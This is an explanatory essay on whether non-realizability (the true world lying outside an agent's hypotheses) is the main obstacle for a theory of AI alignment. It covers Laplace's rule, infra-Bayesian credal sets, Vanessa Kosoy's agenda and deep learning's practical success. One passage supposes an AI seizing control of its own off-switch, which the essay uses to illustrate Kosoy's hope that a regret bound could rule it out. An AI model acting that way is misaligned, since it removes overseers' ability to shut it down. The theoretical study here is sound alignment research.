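# Whether non-realizability is the central obstacle for a theory of alignment

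## What it means for the truth to lie outside an agent's hypotheses

Non-realizability is a term from learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from data. A learning algorithm uses data to choose among a set of candidate descriptions of the world. The setting is realizable if one of the candidates is exactly right and non-realizable if none is. Most theorems about the algorithm's eventual beliefs or behavior do not apply in a non-realizable setting.

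The distinction matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because some researchers hope to prove how an AI will behave before anyone relies on it. One of them, Vanessa Kosoy, argues that a theory behind such proofs has to work in the non-realizable setting, since no AI's hypotheses will include an exact description of the real world. Others reply that practical machine learning works despite wrong models, that very large models come close enough to the truth, or that the theory of agents has worse problems.

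### The basic terms

An agent faces two slot machines and assumes that each pays out with a fixed chance of 10, 50 or 90 per cent. The nine possible combinations are its *hypothesis class*, the set of descriptions of the world it can choose from. Its *prior* is the probability it gives each of them before the first pull, say one ninth apiece. If the left machine really pays with a chance of 50 per cent and the right one with a chance of 90 per cent, the true world is among the nine, and the setting is *realizable*. The prior also has a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives the true world a probability above zero, however small. But if the owner has rigged the right machine to pay on exactly every third pull, no combination of fixed chances describes that. The prior then gives the truth probability zero and is *misspecified*.

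A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing the next action, or the odds of each possible action, from everything the agent has seen so far. "Stay on a machine until it fails twice in a row, then switch" is a policy. *Regret* is how much less reward an agent collects than the best policy for the world it is in. If the best policy would bring in 90 coins on average over 100 pulls and the agent's brings in 70, its regret is 20. A *regret bound* is a proved limit on regret that holds in every world in a stated class. For example, the limit might be 10√n coins after n pulls, whatever the fixed chances of the two machines. After a million pulls, that allows a loss of 10,000 coins, or one coin per hundred pulls, and the allowed loss per pull keeps shrinking.

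Learning, for a Bayesian agent, consists of reweighting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that have to predict one another, sets out the standard form. After a history h and an action a, the agent's forecast of the next observation e is the weighted average of the forecasts its hypotheses ν make:

$$\xi(e \mid h,a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h,a)$$

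When e arrives, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by ν(e | h,a) / ξ(e | h,a). Hypotheses that gave e a higher probability than the average gain weight, and those that gave it a lower probability lose weight. A weight of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the prior is misspecified, the evidence can therefore only shift weight among wrong hypotheses, and the agent may become very confident in one of them.

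An agent cannot avoid the problem by including every possible world in its hypothesis class. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, points to the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, which rule out a learner that treats all environments as possible. A construction by Shane Legg, which Jan Leike repeats in his thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows the difficulty for binary sequences. For any predictor, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the one the predictor considers less likely. The predictor will be wrong at least half the time, forever, even though the sequence contains no randomness and someone who knew how it was constructed could predict it perfectly.

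### What realizability buys

In a deterministic world, an agent whose prior gives the true hypothesis a positive weight w can make only a limited number of wrong predictions. The probability it assigned in advance to what actually happens can never fall below w, because the true hypothesis alone contributes that much. Suppose the agent always guesses the next symbol it considers most probable. When it guesses wrong, the symbol that appeared had a probability of at most one half, so the running product of these probabilities at least halves. That can happen at most log₂(1/w) times before the product reaches its lower bound. The agent therefore makes at most nine wrong guesses ever if the weight is one in a thousand, and at most 29 if it is one in a billion. If the weight is zero, there is no positive lower bound and no limit on the number of mistakes.

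The general result is the merging theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962), which also covers worlds that involve chance. It concerns the largest gap, at each moment, between the agent's probability for a future event and the true probability, taken over all events, including those that concern the entire infinite future. This gap shrinks to zero with probability one under a condition called absolute continuity, which holds if any event to which the agent gives probability zero truly has probability zero. A grain of truth is enough to satisfy the condition. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) notes that absolute continuity is also "essentially" necessary for merging. The true environment may keep changing without ever repeating itself, and may even contain other agents that learn, so long as the prior gives it some weight.

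For agents that act, however, predictions are only guaranteed to converge along the path that the agent's own policy produces. Leike notes in his thesis that the agent learns the value of the actions it takes but may never learn the value of the ones it avoids. In the slot machine example, an agent that starts out nearly sure that the right machine is the poor one can pull the left machine forever, predict its payouts very well, and never find out that the right machine pays more.

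Clever planning does not fix this. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Marcus Hutter studied AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent with a prior over all computable environments. They built "dogmatic" priors, which give every computable environment some weight but put so much on the wrong ones that AIXI gets stuck on any slot machine with a payout above zero. This happens even though its beliefs about the value of its own policy converge to the truth. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein trace a similar failure to worlds where one wrong action can mean a permanent loss. The agent avoids whatever looks dangerous, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct a mistaken fear. Realizability therefore secures accurate prediction of what the agent will actually see, but an agent can still behave badly without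 having a misspecified prior.

### Three coins

How much goes wrong without realizability depends heavily on the case, as a very small example shows. An agent watches an endless series of coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely beforehand. From these assumptions follows Laplace's rule of succession: after n flips with h heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is

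$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Gelb runs this rule against three kinds of coin.

Suppose the coin really has a fixed bias and lands heads 65 per cent of the time. By the law of large numbers, the agent's estimate converges to 0.65. But the agent has spread its prior over a continuum of biases, so each exact value, including 0.65, has probability zero, and strictly by the definition the prior is misspecified. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture that works through a coin with this same bias, concludes that the merging theorem does not apply, because the agent gives probability zero to the frequency of heads settling at exactly 0.65, which is what happens. The forecasts of the next flip still converge. Leike's thesis proves this weaker kind of learning for Laplace's rule and every possible bias, and cites a proof that no predictor can achieve the stronger kind for all biases at once. Gelb counts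 the case as well specified, which seems right for practical purposes because the true bias is in the class and the prior gives some weight to every interval around it.

Now suppose the coin strictly alternates: heads, tails, heads, tails. No fixed bias produces this simple pattern. The estimate settles at 1/2, the best approximation in the class, which is good enough for an agent that only needs the long-run share of heads. It is not good enough for an agent that wants to bet on the next flip. After an even number of flips, the rule gives exactly 1/2. After an odd number, heads is one ahead, so the rule slightly favours heads when the next flip will be tails. The rule therefore never favours the correct side.

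In the last case the coin lands in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. Consider the moment when a run ends. The run just finished makes up about half of all flips so far. The run before it, with the opposite outcome, makes up about a quarter, and the run before that, with the same outcome again, about an eighth. The share of the outcome that has just finished is therefore close to

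$$\frac12+\frac18+\frac1{32}+\dots=\frac{1/2}{1-1/4}=\frac23$$

At the end of each run, Laplace's rule gives the outcome that filled the run a probability of exactly 2/3 for runs of length 1, 4 and 16, and of 3/5, 11/17 and 43/65 for runs of length 2, 8 and 32. The agent therefore starts each new run with odds of about two to one on the outcome that will not occur during it. The estimate takes roughly the first third of the new run to return to 1/2, which is three flips in the run of eight, five in the run of sixteen and eleven in the run of thirty-two. More data do not help, because the estimate swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and each spell of error lasts about twice as long as the one before.

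The sequence with doubling runs is simple. The rule "same as last time" makes only one mistake per run, and an agent that had given the exact sequence a prior weight of one in a thousand would have made at most nine wrong guesses in total. The trouble is that the agent's class does not fit the world. From inside that class, the agent cannot tell whether it faces something like the alternating coin, where its best approximation is tolerable for some purposes, or something like the doubling runs, where no stable approximation exists.

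### Guarantees without the truth

For pure prediction, mathematicians have long had guarantees that don't require realizability. VC theory, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, limits how much worse a predictor chosen on a sample of data can be than the best predictor in its class, even if the best one is poor. Such results usually assume that later data come from the same source as the sample, but *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) loosens this assumption by deriving bounds, with and without realizability, for data whose distribution varies. Reinforcement learning, where an agent acts and collects rewards, is harder. A forecaster can score all its hypotheses on the same data, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it chose, and a model that fits those results well may be badly wrong about other actions. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Alex Appel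 and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) found "few analogous results" for reinforcement learning. Even for a Bayesian who only observes, the best result they found, by Cosma Shalizi, requires the true environment to be ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern, as the coin with doubling runs never does.

Appel and Kosoy's own proposal, infra-Bayesianism, changes what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary hypothesis gives a definite probability to everything, but an infra-Bayesian one can leave some probabilities unspecified. In the simplest version, it is a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its boundary. For a single coin flip, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. When Daniel Filan interviewed Kosoy in 2021 for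 his podcast AXRP, she gave the example of a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, with no opinion about where in that range it lies.

Her more telling example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the bits in between could be anything. The matching credal set contains all distributions that make every second bit zero with certainty, however they treat the rest. Averaging over the set, as a Bayesian might, produces a single distribution with a definite probability for each of the bits in between, which is the sort of opinion the agent wanted to avoid.

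An agent with a credal set needs a rule for comparing policies. The theory scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over all distributions in the set, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest score. (Appel and Kosoy call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution "Murphy".) Suppose the agent may stake one coin at even odds before each bit, or pass. In the positions where the bit is always zero, a bet on zero wins under every distribution in the set, so the agent bets. In the other positions, whichever side it backs, some distribution in the set makes that side certain to lose, while passing loses nothing, so the agent passes. It then earns one coin for every two bits, even if no computer could generate the remaining bits or an enemy chooses them. An agent that holds a single distribution and favours one side on the unknown bits will bet on them. On a sequence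 of Legg's kind, it loses a coin each time, which wipes out everything it earned on the predictable bits.

Because of this caution, an agent that holds only this one credal set passes on the bits in between forever, even if they happen to be zero nine times in ten, and forgoes 0.8 of a coin on average each time. The remedy is to hold many credal sets, with a prior over them, and to learn which of them contain the true world. This brings back something like the grain of truth, since at least one set has to contain the true world, but the requirement is far weaker than before because a set can contain that world without describing all of it. The set of all distributions meets the requirement but is useless, because it contains every world and so gives the agent no guidance. The sets therefore need to be loose enough to contain the true world and tight enough to be useful, and whether an agent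 can learn among them with a good regret bound has to be settled by proof.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who call non-realizability a problem for alignment may be making any of three claims. *Unavoidability* is the claim that real agents always face it, because the actual world is never among the hypotheses a machine can work with. One commenter under Gelb's article uses the word "unavoidable". *Necessity* is the claim that a theory of alignment must handle it, so a proof that assumes realizability cannot justify trust in a real system. *Centrality* is the claim that it is the main obstacle to such a theory.

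Even if every AI will have a wrong model of the world, the errors could be harmless. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge with equations that don't exactly describe any actual piece of steel, and the bridge stands. Errors are also harmless for an agent that only wants to know the long-run share of heads from an alternating coin. To show that a theory of alignment must address non-realizability, one has to argue that the errors that matter for alignment are more like those on the doubling runs.

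Non-realizability could be a problem that a theory of alignment must deal with without being the central one. The agent that never tries the better slot machine can have the truth among its hypotheses, and it needs a different kind of help. When Filan asked Kosoy how big a problem non-realizability is for alignment, she answered that if alignment is to be provable, it is "one of the issues we're going to have to deal with". Her answer implies that we must deal with non-realizability if we want proofs, but calling it the central obstacle would require weighing it against the other issues.

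## Kosoy's case that a theory of agents cannot assume realizability

Kosoy leads research at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, where she and Appel are working on a general mathematical theory of agents. Her case against assuming realizability in such a theory starts from the limits on an agent's computation. An agent can only use hypotheses that it has the resources to compute, and she argues that none of these describes the real world exactly.

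### Too big for its own hypothesis class

A Bayesian agent reweights each of its hypotheses by the probability that hypothesis gave to the latest observation, and chooses an action based on what each hypothesis predicts will follow. Suppose the agent gets these probabilities and predictions by running its hypotheses as programs. If it can carry out a trillion operations between one observation and the next and holds a thousand hypotheses, it can run each one for a billion operations on average. The real world contains the agent, along with everything else that might affect what the agent sees next, including other computers, brains and the weather. Computing the world therefore takes more operations than running the agent, and running the agent takes more than running any one of its hypotheses, so the world can't be one of them.

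Appel and Kosoy made this argument in 2020 and concluded that an AI with general intelligence is "necessarily" in the non-realizable setting. Using a bigger machine doesn't avoid this, because the world then contains the bigger machine. Using an idealized machine doesn't avoid it either. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical predictor that gives some weight to every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Running it would take a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops, and none of Solomonoff's hypotheses describes a world containing such a device. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, extends the point to AIXI, whose hypotheses leave out any world containing another AIXI.

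Kosoy gave a shorter argument on AXRP in 2021 about the part of the world that is the agent itself. If an agent is given a supposedly perfect forecast of its next action, it can do the opposite and make the forecast wrong. Gelb calls the underlying limit "irreflexivity", meaning that no agent can hold a hypothesis more complex than itself. The same problem arises when agents model each other, because a perfect model of someone who has a perfect model of you would include a perfect model of yourself.

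The argument depends less than it seems to on the claim that the world contains the agent. In the standard formalism, a hypothesis takes the agent's action as given and returns the probabilities of the next observation, so it doesn't have to model how the agent chose the action. A chess program, for example, can model the board and the rules perfectly without modeling itself. A hypothesis has to account for the agent's own computation only if that computation affects what the agent observes, for instance because its processor overheats or because someone runs a copy of it to predict what it will do. Real AI systems do face such situations, but the argument doesn't need them, because the other people and computers in the world are already more than the agent could simulate.

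In the 2023 overview, Kosoy shifts the argument from simulating a world to acting well in it. She writes that for an agent to come close to the best average performance under its prior, each hypothesis must typically have a nearly optimal policy that takes little computation. This "usually implies" that the hypothesis itself takes little computation to simulate. The complexity argument has exceptions, so Kosoy needs the word "usually". An agent can sometimes act well in a world it could never compute. For example, a casino may run on machinery that no visitor could simulate, but the visitor's best policy may still be to stay out.

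### A costly hypothesis that is easy to learn

One reader described such an exception in the comments under Gelb's article. The reader agreed that a learner can't simulate a process more complex than itself, but doubted that learning always requires an exact simulation.

The example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A clique is a group of points that are all connected to each other, and an independent set is a group with no lines between its points. An unknown function assigns a whole number to every graph, and the learner has two hypotheses: the number is the size of either the largest clique or the largest independent set. Nobody knows a method that finds either size quickly for every large graph, and most computer scientists believe none exists, so the learner can't simulate either hypothesis. But if it can choose which graph to ask about, it needs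 only one question. It can ask for the number assigned to a graph of 50 points that are all connected to each other. The largest clique in that graph has 50 points and the largest independent set has one, so the answer shows which hypothesis is correct. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the class as a whole and can't depend on how hard its individual members are to compute.

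This is right as a point about learning in general. It is less damaging to a theory of agents, because the learner now knows which function it faces but still can't compute it. If its task is only to name the function, it has finished, but it may be stuck if it must predict the number for a tangled graph of 500 points. In the 2023 overview, Kosoy counts a fact as learned when the agent's behaviour is optimal given that fact. By that standard, a learner that must predict the number has not learned which function it faces. The reader had allowed that the example might rest on a different definition of learning from Gelb's.

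Kosoy's own reply takes another route. She grants the point but calls it "mostly immaterial", since outside contrived examples people rarely find a class that is feasible to learn and yet contains hypotheses too costly to evaluate. She then names three properties that a class would need:

- People can specify it in practice, without already knowing nearly everything about the universe.
- A learner can feasibly learn it.
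- It contains an exact description of the real universe.

She finds it "extremely implausible" that any class has all three, and concludes that non-realizability is unavoidable.

Classes with two of the properties are easy to find. The class of all computer programs takes one line to specify and contains the universe, if the universe is computable, but no feasible learner can search it. A class whose only member is the exact truth leaves nothing to learn, but only an omniscient author could write it down. The nine hypotheses about the two slot machines are easy to specify and learn, but they describe nothing beyond the machines. Kosoy also gives a reason to expect the properties to conflict. People build learning algorithms because they lack much of the knowledge they want the agent to have, and writing in the rest by hand would take too long. The class therefore has to be very broad and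 mostly uninformative, which makes it hard to learn.

That reason strongly supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it, because no theorem in her reply excludes a class with all three properties. The clique example doesn't weaken this support, because there someone has narrowed the possibilities to two before the learner starts. The word "exact" limits the reply, because a person who thinks a good approximation is enough can accept everything Kosoy says here. To answer that person, she needs a case in which an agent with reasonable beliefs does badly because its hypotheses leave something out.

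### A bet that Bob always takes

If all of an agent's hypotheses are easy to compute, the agent assigns probability one to the world being easy to compute. Kosoy described this on the AXRP podcast as a "dogmatic belief" of Bayesian agents. She said the belief is false, and an agent certain of something false can expect trouble. No evidence will correct the belief, as with any misspecified prior.

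Such a belief can still be harmless. Suppose a computer generates bits with a good pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks like coin flips to anyone who doesn't know the starting number. An agent that takes the bits for fair coin flips is wrong, since a fixed rule determines each one. But no forecast the agent has the computing power to make would do better than 50 per cent, so the mistake does it no harm. The mistake becomes harmful when someone else knows what the agent treats as chance and uses that knowledge against it.

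Gelb gives an example of this, with a Bayesian called Bob and a powerful predictor called Omega. There are two yes-no questions, A and B, and for each the chance that the true answer is yes is one half. In every round, Omega picks one of the questions. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Since he thinks that he has an even chance, he expects

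$$\tfrac12(1.10)-\tfrac12(1)=+0.05$$

dollars a round, and he bets. But Omega knows the true answers and can foresee what Bob will say, so it asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Suppose that Bob would answer yes to both questions and that the four combinations of true answers are equally likely:

| True answers to A and B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | either | wins $1.10 |
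| yes, no | B | loses $1 |
| no, yes | A | loses $1 |
| no, no | either | loses $1 |

Bob avoids a loss only if he would be right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time. His real expectation is therefore

$$\tfrac14(1.10)-\tfrac34(1)=-0.475$$

Over 100 rounds, Bob expects to gain $5 but loses $47.50 on average. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair beforehand but together guarantee a loss. Bob's loss isn't strictly guaranteed, since he can win any single round, but it becomes practically certain over many rounds.

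One would expect Bob to learn from this, but learning doesn't help him as long as he keeps two assumptions. He describes his uncertainty with a single probability distribution, and he believes that his answer has no influence on the truth. Let p be his probability, once he has heard the question, that the answer is yes. He can back whichever side he thinks likelier, and that side has a probability of at least one half whatever p is. If q is the larger of p and 1 − p, he expects

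$$1.10\,q-(1-q)=2.1\,q-1\;\ge\;0.05$$

He never refuses, whatever the value of p. Experience can even make him more hopeful. Suppose he has always said yes and notices that yes is correct only a quarter of the time. He concludes that no is correct three quarters of the time and expects to gain 57.5 cents a round by switching. But Omega foresees the switch and starts asking questions whose answer is yes. Considering more hypotheses would not help him either, because a weighted average of distributions is itself a single distribution, so the inequality still holds.

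Gelb's infra-Bayesian, Ingrid, holds a credal set. It contains every distribution in which the four combinations of true answers are equally likely, however Omega's choice of question depends on them. She judges each plan by its lowest expected payoff in the set. If she would bet on both questions, her expected loss is 47.5 cents in the worst case, where Omega asks a question she would get wrong whenever there is one. Betting on A alone is slightly worse, because Omega could ask A whenever she would be wrong about it and B otherwise, for an expected loss of 50 cents. If she refuses every bet, she gets zero under every distribution. She therefore refuses, without having to work out how Omega thinks. But she also refuses if Omega picks its questions by tossing a coin, when betting would earn her an average of five cents a round.

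Bob can avoid the losses without credal sets by giving up the assumption that his answer has no influence on the truth. If he believes that whatever he says becomes false three times out of four, he expects to lose 47.5 cents on either side and declines, just as Ingrid does. Gelb objects that this commits Bob to an odd causal structure. Bob would correctly predict what happens when he bets, but from a false belief about how the world works. That might be good enough for an agent that only needs to stop losing money. It is less attractive for anyone who wants to prove things about the agent, because the agent's safety would depend on a false belief that happens to match its opponent.

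Bob could also toss a coin to decide between yes and no. If Omega can't foresee the toss, Bob is right half the time whichever question he gets, and he does earn five cents a round. The example therefore depends on Omega's foresight as well as its knowledge of the answers. Appel and Kosoy deliberately don't give their agents a guaranteed source of randomness. The agents follow fixed rules and can randomize only by using some device in the world, which may be biased, insecure or missing. This is a reasonable assumption for software, since an opponent with a copy of the program and its random seed can predict every "random" choice.

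Bob loses because every hypothesis in his class is a complete distribution that ignores how his own behaviour influences what he will face, and because Omega can exploit that. The small size of the class does not explain his losses on its own. The example counters the view that a reasonable approximation is always good enough, since Bob's beliefs about the questions themselves are reasonable. It doesn't establish how often an AI would meet anything like Omega.

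### What a proof is worth if its assumptions are false

In the 2023 overview, Kosoy's main reason for wanting a mathematical theory of agents is that researchers could use it to prove, within a model, that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least to support a precise conjecture that it is, as cryptographers do for their protocols. The real AI might still be misaligned if the model's assumptions were false. Kosoy compares this to a provably secure protocol, which doesn't protect a user whose password is a birthday. But researchers would then only have to check the assumptions, whereas without a theory they would have to trust a series of informal steps, any of which might be mistaken or hide an assumption. She expects that checking the assumptions carefully may require knowledge from physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

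Realizability does badly by this standard. If the complexity argument is right, we already know that the agent's hypothesis class doesn't contain the true world. A proof that an AI will learn what people value if its class contains the true world would then not apply to the world we live in.

Every theory idealizes, and Kosoy accepts some idealizations herself. She considers AIXI a useful toy model for some questions, although no computer could run it. Engineers' equations fit no actual piece of steel exactly, but engineers can usually estimate how much a small flaw matters and add a safety margin to cover it. The limit on wrong guesses in a deterministic world allows no such margin, because the limit no longer holds once the truth has no weight in the prior, even if the agent's best hypothesis is very nearly right. In 2023 Kosoy still considered non-realizable reinforcement learning much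 less well understood than prediction, though she cited some results.

Kosoy instead assumes something weaker that could be true, that the world has some simple properties an agent can learn and use. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the sequence of posts that Gelb's article opens, applies this to worlds that move from one state to another. The agent groups detailed states into coarse ones and assumes nothing about what happens inside each, yet it still has a performance guarantee in the detailed world.

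*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an essay by a sympathetic critic, describes how Kosoy hopes to derive a guarantee of safety from a guarantee of performance. If the designers set things up correctly, an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly on its objective. A regret bound proves that the AI will score well, so it will not seize the switch. The critic is sceptical of such indirect arguments and would prefer to address the off-switch problem directly. Even if one accepts this reasoning, the regret bound must hold in the real world, where the switch is, and a bound that requires realizability gives no assurance that it does.

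Kosoy also doubts that experiments can replace theory. Without a theory, she argues, it is hard to be confident that results will carry over to new domains, larger scales or different architectures. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, she says that to be persuaded an AI is aligned, she would want a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions have passed computational experiments and fit the findings of other sciences.

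None of this implies that an AI needs realizability to be capable. In another post in the same collection, Kosoy suggests that with enough computing power a human mind could become realizable for a learning algorithm while the world as a whole remains far from realizable. An algorithm that only works in the realizable setting could then learn to imitate a person, and so reason tolerably well about a world it could never model directly. The 2023 overview similarly observes that evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that some guarantee covering unfamiliar environments exists and that a theory could state it. A sceptic could use the same fact to argue that agents can do without the theory.

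Kosoy's broadest argument is that every fundamental question about intelligent agency matters for alignment, not just non-realizability. She reasons that if an AI lacks some aspect of agency that we don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, unaligned AIs. If it has that aspect without our knowing why or how, it is probably unaligned, because "alignment is a small target" and any important phenomenon we can't explain is likely to make us miss it.

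The second half of this dilemma is more doubtful. An AI could have abilities that nobody can explain and that don't affect its goals, and builders can sometimes measure and limit the effects of a phenomenon they don't understand. Kosoy would presumably reply, as in her argument about extrapolation, that measurements made today need not hold for a much more capable system. But even if the dilemma is sound, it applies equally to every other gap in the theory of agents, such as how an agent can learn in a world with traps, where some mistakes are irreversible, or how it can care about things it never observes. The dilemma can therefore show that a theory of alignment must deal with non-realizability, but not that non-realizability is the main obstacle.

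### How central she says the problem is

Kosoy gave non-realizability the most weight when she introduced infra-Bayesianism. In 2020, Appel and Kosoy presented the theory as the solution to a problem that "plagues" Bayesian reinforcement learning, and described the realizable setting as usually only a toy model. In an interview with AXRP a year later, she added that several other open questions involve non-realizability: agents that are part of the world they reason about, agents that improve themselves, and decision puzzles in which someone has predicted your choice. If these are all the same problem, non-realizability deserves a central place. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she again described infra-Bayesianism as a theory she and Appel came up with to solve non-realizability.

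The 2023 overview is more measured. Kosoy lists five key problems: limited computing resources, guarantees that hold in each particular environment, values that concern things the agent doesn't observe, the privileged position that AIXI-like agents assume they have in the universe, and a theory of the imperfect agents that actually exist. Non-realizability is the last of three subproblems under the guarantees, after traps and worlds where an agent has to guess a long password before it can get any reward. She also complains that people conflate her agenda with infra-Bayesianism, which she calls a notable part of it but not the only one.

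Non-realizability matters more to her than its place in that list suggests. She derives it from the first key problem, limited computing resources, so any agent that a computer can run will face it. She thinks the two problems listed beside it, traps and password games, show that researchers have defined the usual guarantees badly, while non-realizability may show that they have defined the agent badly. The theory she built to deal with it also supports much of the rest of the agenda, including Physicalist Superimitation, her hypothetical protocol for an AI that learns its user's values and acts on them.

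Kosoy has more recently made bolder claims for the agenda and said less about non-realizability. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) called the agenda "our last best chance" of solving the technical alignment problem, and she repeated the claim in January 2026. The nine example projects in the 2025 post range from agents that reason about their own thinking to theorems about which kinds of agents a selection process produces. Two of the nine mention credal sets in their titles, and none mentions non-realizability. Her list of posts also includes an April 2025 announcement of a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-making, so she had not dropped the subject.

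Kosoy's priorities are clearest in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal for CORAL that names three main areas of work. One is a theory of how learning algorithms exploit the fact that regularities in the world are built up from smaller parts, which she thinks may explain why deep learning generalizes as it does. Another is a theory of agents that reason about their own reasoning, which she expects to help with traps. The third is the interaction of several agents. She mentions the grain-of-truth problem only in this third area, saying that it prevents classical learning theory from analysing such cases and that infra-Bayesianism might avoid it. Across these texts, she claims that non-realizability is unavoidable and that a theory of agents must handle it, but she never calls it the main obstacle to a theory of alignment. She reserves her strongest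 language for the agenda as a whole.

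## The objection that deep learning already copes with wrong models

Kosoy allows that an AI can become capable without realizability, and she gives evolution as an example. Sceptics can now point to a better example in deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. It trains neural networks, which are programs with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm gradually changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on its training examples. Nobody proves beforehand that the true world is among the things such a network can learn to describe, and if Kosoy's complexity argument is right, it isn't. The networks still write software, translate, and advise people on problems the developers never thought of.

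On this view, realizability matters for proofs but may not matter for behaviour, since a good result can occur without a theorem that guarantees it. A proponent can accept that real agents always face non-realizability and still deny that a theory of alignment must handle it.

The objection also explains why the examples so far look so bad. Laplace's rule and Bob the Bayesian both rely on a few assumptions that somebody wrote down in advance, and no evidence can change those assumptions. A modern AI system gets most of its assumptions from data and has several ways of correcting them.

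### How trained systems make up for a wrong model

Laplace's rule fails on the coin with doubling runs because its designer assumed that the flips are independent. A network trained on many kinds of sequences isn't tied to that assumption, and it can learn the rule "same as last time" if enough of the sequences come in runs. Broad training data therefore fix misspecification that comes from a designer's narrow choice of hypotheses.

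Deep learning's successes don't show what a network will do in situations unlike the ones it trained on. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that infinitely many functions can match the training data but differ on other inputs. The problem is called *underspecification* when several hypotheses in the class fit the data equally well but differ in this way. More data rule out some of these hypotheses, but nobody can collect data on situations that have not yet arisen.

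A language model can also adapt without any change to its weights by using its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Given the first thirty flips of a strange coin, it may recognize the pattern and continue it. This resembles Bayesian reweighting, with training supplying a stock of patterns and the context showing which one applies. Adapting this way corrects a wrong guess about which familiar kind of situation the model is in, but it can't help if training never gave the model the means to pick up the pattern.

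ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract puzzle environments that test how efficiently an AI learns new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a software layer that rival developers can't use, and 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral one. Even the lower score is impressive for unfamiliar puzzles, but the environments are closed and deterministic, and the organizers stress that they don't capture the complexity of the real world. A fairly small program can generate each environment, so a model could plausibly represent it exactly. The scores may therefore be better evidence of fast learning in a nearly realizable setting than of coping with a world too large to describe.

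Feedback during a task can help even an agent that has no good model. A thermostat keeps a room warm without any model of the weather, and a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. This makes Bob's troubles look less serious. Suppose we replace him with an agent that simply keeps running averages of what betting and refusing have earned. After forty bets, its average for betting is almost certainly negative, while refusing costs nothing, so it stops betting without needing a credal set.

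The lesson costs that agent only about $19. The lesson would be no use if a single bet could ruin the agent, or if the losses only showed up years later. Feedback repairs a wrong model when mistakes show up quickly and are small enough to recover from, and when the signal measures what people actually want.

Developers can also retrain a system when the world changes, for instance when a new law passes or a software library drops a function. This repairs a model that was once adequate but is now outdated, provided someone notices. Until then, the system acts on the old model. Continual training while the system is in use shortens the delay, but AISI points out that it only bounds average regret, so individual errors could still occur. Retraining can also make models forget their safety constraints. AISI lists as an open question how quickly this happens during repeated fine-tuning (further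 training on new data), and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on the rate.

Together these mechanisms cover much of what goes wrong in ordinary use, but they give little protection against a mistake that is disastrous the first time it happens or an opponent who searches for inputs that make the system fail.

### What success on long tasks shows

Long tasks are a good test of whether the correction works, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and any mistake the agent doesn't repair ruins the result. If each step goes well with probability p, independently of the others, then finishing half the time requires

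$$p^{500}=\tfrac12,\qquad p\approx 0.9986$$

The agent can leave only about one mistake unrepaired in 720 steps. To do this with a badly wrong model, it would have to be very good at recovering from mistakes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task these systems can handle. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, then fits a curve relating those times to an AI's chance of success. The AI's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. GPT-5, added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, though METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

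This is strong evidence that a system with an inexact model can do a great deal. But the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR makes them self-contained and clearly specified so that a program can score them. Feedback works best under those conditions. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

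The failures aren't spread evenly either. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Occasional slips wouldn't explain the tasks it failed every time. It seems to lack something those tasks require, although we can't tell from the scores whether that is a hypothesis, a skill or a piece of information.

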